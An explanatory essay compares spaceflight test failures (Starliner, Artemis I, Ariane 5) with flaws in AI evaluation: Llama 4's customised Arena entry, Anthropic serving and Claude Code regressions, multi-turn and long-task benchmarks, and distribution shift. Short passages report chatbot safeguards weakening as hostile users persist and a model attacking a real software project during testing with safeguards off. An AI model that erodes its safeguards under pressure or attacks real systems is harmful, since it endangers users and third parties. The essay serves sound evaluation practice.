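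The pin on STS-93 weighed 1.5 grams and struck the nozzle at 800 to 900 feet per second (about 240 to 270 metres per second). It split three of the 1,080 cooling tubes, and hydrogen leaked out. The engine burned extra oxygen to make up for the leak. The oxygen ran low, and the main engines shut down about 0.16 seconds early. This left the shuttle 16 feet (5 metres) per second too slow, which the crew could correct with its smaller engines.

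NASA's team called the decision to skip the firing a serious lapse in either judgement or attention to the engine's records. New engines and overhauled parts had to have a ground firing before flight, but a "standard repair" did not necessarily need one. Calling the pin repair "standard" also kept the pins out of the reviews where managers decided whether the shuttle was ready. When the team searched the main problem database for earlier ejections, many were missing.

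### How a tested AI model differs from the released one

An AI product has several parts, and a company can change any of them without changing the product's name. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and a company may have several variants of them. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An effort setting controls how long the model reasons before answering. The scaffold gives the model tools and memory, and safeguards block dangerous requests. Serving software runs the weights on the company's computers.

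In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A different variant had already done well on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a website that rates models by asking people which of two unnamed models' answers they prefer. The site's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised its entry for human preference (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed their rules.

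Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, as quoted by Willison, gave the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that the entry's name included "experimental". But the entry gave no warning that the score did not belong to the model people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental variant wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. The standard version came 32nd when the site tested it.

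*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the same site, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in March 2025 alone. The site let companies do this without publishing every result. If 27 equally good variants each receive a rating with some random error, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors above their true value. The audit shows that Meta could have benefited from this, but not how much of the 1417 rating came from luck.

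A company can also test the right weights and then run them on faulty systems. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run the company's Claude models made some answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8 per cent of that model's requests. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

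The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

The third bug emerged when engineers removed an old workaround. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the serving software chooses each token from the most likely candidates. In December 2024 engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been masking a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This bug appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, and it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

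Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had first tried changes on small groups of users, but these did not reveal the problem. Anthropic explained that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, the evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The first fault was also too rare for an average score to show it. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests, so it could have lowered a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

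In March and April 2026 the company had trouble with the scaffold and settings of Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default effort from high to medium, because some users had faced very long waits. It changed the setting back on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
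- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. It removed the line on 20 April.

Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API did not have these problems. An evaluator who tested the models that way would have missed the problems Claude Code's users were having.

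The effort setting differs from the other two cases because Anthropic had measured a slight loss of quality before making the change. It thought the shorter waits were worth the loss, but users disagreed. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks and seen no harm. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop only when engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. The bug in clearing old reasoning had passed code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff.

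InfoQ (2026), a software news site, stressed that staff often used a different build from the public one. Anthropic now says more of them will use the exact public build. That should help, but it would not have been enough here, because an unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even in public builds. Engineers also had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then resume it to see the bug.

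Stella Laurenzo's published analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files provides some outside evidence for the decline. It found that the model increasingly edited code without studying it first. InfoQ noted that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in her report, though the symptoms match closely. Session files alone can show when behaviour changed, but not why, and the first two changes were both in force from 26 March to 7 April.

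### Testing with the safeguards off

Evaluators sometimes test a different version on purpose. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and often add separate programs that block the request or the answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could carry out the attack learns little from a refusal, because a model scores zero whether it refuses the task or cannot do it. So the evaluator may ask the developer to turn off the blocking programs, or to supply a variant trained not to refuse.

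This matters because safeguards can fail. Some users find wordings that get past them, and thieves might steal the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing. In each case, someone ends up with something close to the version the evaluator tested.

If the model fails the dangerous task even without safeguards, the developer has a strong argument that the public version cannot do it either. This argument depends on whether the evaluator gave the model good tools and enough attempts, since a poor scaffold can hide an ability as effectively as a refusal can. If the model succeeds, the evaluator still does not know how easily someone could defeat the safeguards, or how the public version would respond to an ordinary user. To find out, the evaluator has to test the public version, including by having skilled people try to get past its safeguards.

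The risk of misuse is roughly the chance that someone gets past the safeguards multiplied by the harm they could then do. Testing a product without its safeguards helps estimate only the harm, so anyone who treats the result as the risk of the released product will overstate that risk. But a developer who tests only the released product, and takes its refusals as proof that it lacks the ability, will understate the risk.

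Training a model not to refuse can also change abilities unrelated to refusing. Like the engineers' margin tests, a test of such a variant cannot replace a rehearsal of real use. The test report should list the missing safeguards as a test exception. Such tests also need a secure environment. In July 2026, a model attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it with its cyber safeguards off.

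### Deciding what to test again

JPL's board drew a strict rule from the leg test. If an error in the set-up spoils an important test, engineers must correct the error and run the test again. They must also repeat a test if they change any hardware or software involved in it.

The same project had managed this with another late repair. Engineers found cracked diodes in three of the lander's electronics boxes, replaced ten and renewed the coating on 168 others. They then put the boxes through vibration and temperature tests, reinstalled them and checked every function of the spacecraft. After rewiring the leg sensors, however, they checked only that the new wiring worked, which did not replace the test that the bad wiring had spoiled.

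AI companies could hardly follow JPL's rule exactly. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days in April 2026. Repeating every evaluation for each version would be slow and expensive, so developers have to choose when to repeat them, and they can choose badly if they judge a change by its size. Small things can cause problems, as did the prompt instruction that harmed Claude Code, which was about two lines long, and the shuttle pin, which was an inch long.

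It is safer to judge a change by the worst thing it could do. NASA's team wanted the shuttle programme to review its standard repairs on this basis and decide which needed a ground firing. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and will test the effect of each line. It also says it will run longer trials of changes that might make the model less capable, and release them gradually.

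Removing something should count as a change, since Anthropic exposed the compiler fault by taking out a workaround. New settings should count too. JPL's board wanted engineers to test each phase of a mission with the values that would be in place when the phase began, and to repeat the test if anyone changed them. AI evaluators should likewise record the model variant, prompt, effort setting, scaffold, safeguards and serving software with each result, so that people can tell later whether the result still applies.

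The repeated test also has to be large enough to detect the loss people are worried about. Suppose a model passes about half the tasks in a set of 500, and a developer compares two versions on separate sets of that size. Chance alone will typically move the difference by about 3 percentage points, as much as the drop that the added prompt line caused, if that drop was in percentage points. The developer would need over 4,000 tasks for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

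When a team decides not to repeat a test, it can still record the change and the reason in a test exception. On Mars Polar Lander, that would have put the unrepeated leg test on a list for managers to review before launch.

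## Reproducing the environment and the order of events

Engineers can test the exact article that will fly and still be misled if the test chamber differs from the flight in a way that matters. NASA learned this from Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts around the Moon in its Artemis programme. Orion first flew to the Moon in late 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission, and its heat shield came back with damage that ground tests had not predicted.

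### The Artemis I heat shield

Orion returned at nearly 25,000 miles per hour (40,000 kilometres per hour) and met temperatures of nearly 5,000°F (2,800°C). Avcoat, the material covering its base, is supposed to char and wear away gradually in that heat. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), the char instead cracked and broke off in fragments at more than 100 places. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, and a crew would have survived. But the auditors warned that debris of that size and quantity could have made one of the parachutes fail.

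The cause was the path Orion took on its return. It used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere to slow down, rises out again, and then re-enters for the final descent, which lets it fly farther before landing. In December 2024 NASA explained what had happened inside the Avcoat during the return.

As Avcoat heats up, it breaks down and gives off gas, which normally escapes through the char. Between the two dips, the heating at the surface eased, but heat kept building up inside the material and producing gas. The weaker heating also slowed char formation, so the gas could not easily escape. The pressure rose until the outer layer cracked and pieces came off.

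Before the flight, engineers simulated the skip on the ground with the events in the right order, but at much higher heating rates than Orion later experienced. At the higher rates, a permeable char formed quickly, gas escaped through it, and the Avcoat wore away as designed.

The recovered shield provided good evidence for this explanation. Engineers knew before launch that some patches of its Avcoat were permeable, and those patches did not crack. The whole shield went through the same entry, so permeability probably explains the difference. Engineers also took about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 heating tests. One test put permeable and non-permeable Avcoat side by side in an arc jet, which blasts samples with very hot gas. An independent group reviewed the work for three months and agreed on the cause. The agreement was unanimous, according to AmericaSpace's *Artemis II Orion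 Heatshield Update* (2024).

Even after the flight, engineers struggled to build the right test. In May 2024, NASA's inspector general noted that they had recreated the char loss but not the exact response of the material or the conditions of the flight. NASA later reproduced the entry more accurately by improving the arc jet and using measurements from Artemis I, which engineers did not have when they designed the original tests.

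### When a harsher test is not a safer one

Engineers who test with margin assume that a part will survive the mission if it survives harsher conditions in the test. This is sound when damage only increases with load; for example, a strut that holds ten tonnes will also hold five.

Harsher heating was not a conservative test of the Avcoat, because heat produced both gas and the char that let the gas out. The balance between the two was worst at moderate heating. The high heating rates in ground tests were harder on the surface but easier on the layer underneath. A harsher test is therefore conservative only if it makes the part fail in the same way as the flight would. To judge that, engineers have to know how the part could fail, and in this case they found out after the flight.

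NASA's 2002 definition of "test as you fly" includes margin as well as accuracy. Artemis I is a reason to run the accurate test first and then add margin, rather than substitute one for the other.

NASA concentrated its sound tests for the launch tower on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20. For low frequencies it relied mainly on data from the Space Shuttle, a different vehicle. At the Artemis I launch, vibrations of between 6 and 8 hertz forced open cabinets of electrical equipment, and corrosive exhaust got in. Louder tests above 150 hertz would not have exposed this weakness. The repairs to the launch facilities cost more than $26 million, while the programme had set aside $5 million.

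Electronic circuit breakers in Orion's power system also opened 24 times without a command. From ground testing, NASA had expected this not to happen at all. Investigators traced the openings to radiation.

### What NASA changed, and what Artemis II showed

The Artemis II capsule already had its heat shield, made of the same Avcoat. NASA kept the shield and changed the entry. Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* reported that NASA shortened the planned entry distance from about 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700 (4,260 kilometres to 3,150) to cut Orion's descent time. For later missions, NASA is making Avcoat that is permeable throughout.

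The inspector general had warned that a new entry route could put more stress on the shield or cause new failures. The objection was fair, since nobody had flown that route either, and this time four people would be on board.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) found that the heat shield lost much less char than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and performed in line with the arc jet tests done after that flight. The commander, Reid Wiseman, noticed a little char loss on the shoulder, where the shield meets the cone of the capsule. The launch tower, which NASA had strengthened in some places and made more flexible in others, suffered minimal damage.

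This is good support for NASA's explanation, because engineers made their prediction before the flight and it came true. But it was only one flight, and it tested neither the old shield on the old route nor the more permeable Avcoat. The crew on the first mission to use that material will again depend on ground tests, although the tests are now better.

### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule had a problem with the order of events on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. It launched on 20 December 2019 on an Atlas V rocket made by United Launch Alliance (ULA). As planned, the rocket released it on a path that would have brought it back to Earth. Starliner was supposed to fire its own engines 31 minutes after launch to reach a stable orbit, but they did not fire.

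Starliner tracked the time since launch with a clock that it set from the rocket's computer. The rocket sets the correct launch time only in the final part of the countdown. A coding error made Starliner read the time too early, so its clock was wrong by about 11 hours (Burghardt, 2020, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*). By that clock, the time for the engine firing had long passed, so the software skipped it.

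Controllers in Houston tried to send the command themselves but had trouble getting a radio link. By the time they succeeded, the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

Boeing and ULA had tested their software together, but they ended the simulation when the capsule left the rocket, only minutes before the missed engine firing was due. According to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, John Mulholland, who ran the Starliner programme for Boeing, told reporters that running the joint test "for a number of minutes longer" would have uncovered the error.

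Boeing tested the later phases separately, in what Mulholland called chunks. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours of computer time, and the team thought it more logical to test the mission piece by piece. Shorter tests are easier to repeat, and their faults are easier to trace. But a test that starts in mid-mission needs a starting time, which the engineers setting it up would naturally enter correctly. Each piece could then pass its test, even though an error in one piece caused a failure in the next.

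So the joint test's short length mattered less than the fact that it stopped where responsibility passed from ULA to Boeing. White and Tilney's method is meant to make somebody responsible for this kind of handover.

The clock error prompted Boeing's engineers to search the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit, and they found a fault that could have been far worse. Before re-entry, the capsule sheds its service module, which carries the main thrusters. The module then fires its thrusters to move away. The software that controls this needed one map of the thrusters and valves for the joined spacecraft and another for the module on its own, but Boeing had included only the first. Without the second, the module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

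Boeing had missed this because engineers tested the software with an emulator that also had the wrong map. The real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the thrusters. It was back in the laboratory by the time of the flight, so engineers could run the sequence on the real hardware, see the fault and send up a correction before the capsule came home.

Boeing needed to test the whole sequence and use the real equipment. A continuous 25-hour test would have missed the thruster fault if engineers had run it with the same emulator, and a test with the real controller would have missed the clock error if it had stopped at separation.

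Starliner's preflight testing also lacked a realistic radio environment. In flight, the spacecraft had difficulty locking on to NASA's relay satellites 37 times in two days, all but one of them over northern Europe and Russia. Investigators blamed radio interference.

NASA classed the flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004. A joint review team from NASA and Boeing made 61 recommendations in March 2020 and 80 by July:

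- 35 on processes and operations, including more people in reviews;
- 21 on testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight;
- 10 on checking software requirements;
- 7 on corrections to the software;
- 7 on hardware and on recording what engineers had learned.

Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, admitted that NASA had supervised the software too lightly. He suggested that its staff had paid more attention to SpaceX, whose methods were less familiar to them.

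Boeing had completed all 80 actions by June 2021, according to SpaceNews. Stuck valves then delayed the next flight by months. Starliner reached the station on that flight, but three of its thrusters failed. A later investigation, reported by Aerospace America, concluded that the earlier inquiries had not found the root causes of the problems they examined. Longer software tests were the right fix for the clock error but could do little about the valves.

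### Long conversations with AI models

Evaluators of AI models often split up the job in a similar way. Many benchmarks send a model one complete request and score the reply. Others, as *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) notes, have the model answer the next message in a recorded conversation. As in Boeing's chunks, the tester supplies a clean starting point, so the model never has to carry on from its own earlier mistakes.

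In use, conversations can run to hundreds of messages. Models also work as agents, where a scaffold lets them take many steps on their own using tools that can return errors or irrelevant results. The order of events can matter too, as with the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions resumed after a long break.

A chatbot's safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial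 Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) saw the same tendency in a small test of three open models, whose replies became less safe the longer a hostile user persisted.

An AI evaluation can go wrong in much the same way as the heat shield test. A request that looks ordinary on its own, and is worrying only because of what the user wrote earlier, can be harder to handle than a plainly dangerous one, which is easy to recognise. An evaluator who opens with the plainly dangerous request may still regard it as the hardest case.

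In October 2025, OpenAI put its updated GPT-5 model at over 95 per cent reliability in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published in May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains on long conversations written to imitate high-risk situations. Safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others.

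The announcement doesn't give the rates behind those percentages, but a rate that rises by half must have started at two-thirds or lower, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the rate started at half or lower. So before the update, the model gave the intended response in at most two-thirds of these difficult self-harm cases, even though OpenAI had reported 95 per cent on a different test seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed, but a high score on one set of long conversations did not guarantee a high score on another.

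### Why models get lost

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on ordinary tasks, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they called shards. The instructions covered programming, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, describing tables and summarising documents. The task in one arithmetic problem is to work out when a boy will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long he needs to get ready, then adds the numbers one message at a time.

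A second model played the user and revealed at most one shard of the instruction per message. The team ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each of three settings, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. Performance fell for every model when the instruction arrived in pieces, by 39 per cent on average.

Splitting an instruction might have lost some of its meaning, so the researchers also gave models all the shards at once as a list. Scores stayed at about 95 per cent of the original level, so the drop came from spreading the information over the conversation. The table shows GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks, with two remedies the researchers tried.

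| What the model received | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The whole instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the shards in one message, as a list | 90.9 |
| One shard per message | 59.1 |
| One shard per message, with everything repeated in a final message | 76.6 |
| One shard per message, each message repeating all the earlier shards | 65.3 |

Repeating everything at the end helped most, but it is unrealistic as a fix, because software can't know which message will be the last.

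The ten repeated runs showed that the models could still do most of the tasks in the split version, but much less consistently. For each instruction, the researchers measured aptitude, roughly how well a model does in a good run, as the 90th percentile of the ten scores. They measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the single message to the split version, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability more than doubled. The best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

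The researchers found several reasons in the transcripts. Models tended to offer a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with guesses, and then to keep building on that answer even when new information contradicted it. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Removing most of the randomness from the models' word choice helped little, although it makes single answers far more consistent.

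This happened even in short conversations. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and its cheaper version, the researchers split the same 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces and found that two pieces were enough to cause it.

One objection to the design is that real users seldom give out one fact at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that this may seem unrealistic and adversarial. But they also made the task easier in other ways, since their simulated user always eventually provided everything the model needed and never changed its mind. They think the real losses are probably larger, which is possible, though the experiment can't establish it.

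Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lose any ability, and they present a method that makes the drop much smaller. The cause matters for fixing the problem, but under either explanation a test that puts everything in one message will miss the effect.

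### Measurements on newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team repeated the tests in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onwards, and the average drop shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, as The Decoder reported in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The improvement was greatest in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

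In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models answered better when they could look things up in documents, but they still did worse when a question came in pieces. The search method with the best results on questions asked all at once had the largest absolute drop.

*ToolTurns*, from November 2026, is closer to the way people use an assistant with tools. Each of its 2,620 conversations starts with a vague request, such as a question about when "the big game" is. The model must find out which sport, team and month the user means, then choose among dozens of functions. A simulated user follows up with two related requests. Another model judges whether each request was fully met, and its verdicts agreed reasonably well with human annotators' verdicts. These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of the nine models.

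| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 24.9 |

All nine models did best on the first request. The last column matters most to someone who needs the whole conversation to work, and even the best model succeeded there only two times in five. An evaluator who had tested Opus 4.8 on opening requests alone would have reported 75 per cent. Much of the difference between that figure and the one in the last column arises because a model has three chances to fail instead of one. If the three results were independent, Opus 4.8 would get all of them right about 34 per cent of the time.

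The smaller decline from one request to the next is harder to interpret. The judge assessed each follow-up using only the tool results from that part of the conversation, so it could mark a model down for correctly reusing something it had found earlier. Gholami and colleagues don't know how often this happened. GPT-OSS-120B lost points partly because, in more than half its conversations, it wrote an answer without using the command that marks a request as finished. The test conditions were also still more controlled than real ones, because the tool results were recorded or simulated and no other agent was changing anything while the model worked.

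*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) avoids the objection about simulated users by using real patients' medical questions, drawn from 238 threads. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 on the first follow-up, while Claude Haiku fell from 72.3 to 51.9. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the question, though the drop matters to patients either way.

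### Long tasks

A related problem affects agents even when no user is involved. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the result, it completes *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable per step finishes a 20-step task 82 per cent of the time, and one that is 99.9 per cent reliable finishes it 98 per cent of the time. The difference looks small on this short test, but over 200 steps the first agent finishes 13 per cent of the time and the second 82 per cent.

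Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide, but measured results have the same general shape. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers nine models and 10,664 runs, found that success fell steadily with length wherever a task was not trivial for the model. It concludes that a pass at a benchmark's usual length reveals almost nothing about performance on tasks twenty steps longer. That is a fair warning about passes, but it is too strong as a general rule, since an agent that fails at 20 steps is unlikely to succeed at 40.

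Success rates can fall steeply as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened the same kinds of task in stages. On physical-action tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 per cent to 41, then 26, then 7, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96 per cent to 4. Both models are from 2025.

Stronger models hold up better on longer tasks. Across the ten models and 23,392 runs in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), average success fell from 76 per cent on short tasks to 52 per cent on very long ones, but three models stayed at about 80 per cent or higher. GLM-4.5 Air, which had the best score on short tasks, dropped from 95 per cent to 67, so choosing a model for long tasks by its results on short ones would have meant picking the wrong one. Length mattered much less for extracting structured information, where the measure of partial success hardly changed.

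The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is increasing quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long skilled people need. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports METR's 2025 finding that models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a person under four minutes, but less than 10 per cent of the time on tasks over four hours. The task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 it had reached 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR figures reported by akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*.

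Results on long tasks therefore go out of date within months, usually because newer models do better. But METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and most employers would want a much higher success rate before leaving an agent alone with a day's work.

Evaluators often can't run every test for as long as the real job takes, but they can run it at several lengths, measure how fast the success rate falls, and record the longest run as a test exception. A trend from short runs can still miss a failure that appears only in longer ones. In simulations for STEP Mission 1, the first orbit always went well, and a problem appeared only when engineers continued into a second orbit. They could not have predicted it from the earlier results.

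## When the inputs in use differ from the inputs in the test

A test can also mislead because its mix of cases differs from the mix in use. Suppose a system is right on 95 per cent of easy cases and 60 per cent of hard ones. If nine test cases in ten are easy, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent. If its users bring easy and hard cases in equal numbers, it will be right 77.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy falls only because more of the cases are hard.

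This is distribution shift, where "distribution" means how often each kind of case turns up.

### Three kinds of shift

Write p(x, y) for the share of test cases that have input x and right answer y, and q(x, y) for the share of such cases in use. Let L(x, y) be 1 if the system gets that case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then, adding up over every possible case:

- expected error in the test = Σ p(x, y) × L(x, y)
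- expected error in use = Σ q(x, y) × L(x, y)

L is the same in both lines, so any gap between the two errors comes from the difference between p and q. Statisticians classify shifts by what changes between p and q.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input arrives | The chance of each answer, given the input | A clinic starts to see more patients who are hard to diagnose |
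| Label shift | How common each outcome is | What the cases with each outcome look like | A disease becomes rarer, but its symptoms don't change |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | In the simplest case, the inputs | After an election, a question about who is president has a new answer |

A tester can sometimes correct an old score for covariate shift or label shift without running a new test. After a concept shift, the answers in the old test are out of date, so the tester needs new ones. People who make corrections typically assume either covariate shift or label shift, according to *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022). They can't easily check this assumption before release because they don't yet have the right answers for cases from real use.

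### Correcting a score for a new mix

Under covariate shift, the system's average error on a given input, e(x), is the same in the test and in use. The expected error in use is therefore Σ q(x) × e(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives:

error in use = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test's mix of cases, with each error multiplied by a weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). So a tester who knows how common each input will be in use can estimate the error in use from the old test results. This step is usually called importance weighting, and *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls it "a classic trick". *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the idea of covariate shift to Shimodaira (2000).

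Suppose the test in the first example had 1,000 cases, 900 easy and 100 hard. To match an even mix of easy and hard cases, each easy case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and each hard case gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The system was right on 855 easy cases and 60 hard ones, so its weighted score is 855 × 0.556 + 60 × 5, or about 775 out of 1,000, which is the 77.5 per cent that users would see.

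The correction has a price, because half of the new estimate now rests on 100 cases. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of cases from real use that would give an equally precise answer:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. If nine cases in ten were hard in use, it would be about 123. The formula is a rule of thumb, since it depends only on the weights and not on how much the errors vary.

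*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) warns that weighting can fail when the effective sample size is small. One remedy in that paper is to describe each input by fewer features, which makes the two mixes look more alike, but the tester may drop a feature that affects the error. Another remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), a lower power makes the estimate steadier but leaves more of the shift uncorrected. The best power depends on things the tester usually doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is.

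Weighting cannot help with an input that the test never contained. Its p(x) is zero, so its weight is undefined, and there is no test result to multiply by the weight. A tester can only work out limits on the system's overall accuracy. Suppose 20 per cent of the cases in use are of a kind missing from the test, and the system is right on 91.5 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy could be from 73.2 per cent, if it fails on all the new cases, to 93.2 per cent, if it gets them all right.

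The tester also has to know the mix of inputs in use. A chatbot's input can be any text, and the mix of requests shifts from one release to the next, so evaluators have to sort requests into types and estimate how common each type is. If a developer publishes a score for each type as well as an average, customers can weight the scores to fit their own work.

### An alarm for a rare condition

Label shift can make a good alarm nearly useless. Consider one with 80 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it sounds for 80 per cent of the people who have a condition, and 90 per cent specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90 per cent of those who don't. If r is the share of people who have the condition, the share of alarms that are right is:

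0.8 × r / [0.8 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r)]

Testers often build a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. On such a set, an alarm that catches 80 per cent of positive cases and sounds for 10 per cent of negative ones is right 89 per cent of the time it sounds. If 2 per cent of the people it is used on have the condition, that figure falls to 14 per cent. Out of 1,000 people, the alarm catches 16 of the 20 who have the condition and also sounds for 98 of the 980 who don't.

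The alarm's overall accuracy, the share of all people it classifies correctly, rises from 85 per cent in the first setting to about 90 per cent in the second. An alarm that never sounded would be 98 per cent accurate in the second setting. A report that gave only accuracy would therefore show an improvement, even though staff answering the alarm would find that six out of seven alerts were false.

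A tester can predict this without new data if the label-shift assumption holds and someone knows how common the condition is, which is the only number the formula requires.

### Ariane 5's first flight

Reweighting could not have prevented the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because the fault arose at values that no earlier flight had reached. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded.

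The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software reused from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. Both rockets carried inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's angles and movements. Part of their software aligns them before launch and serves no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4 it ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

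The software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number never came near that limit. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert.

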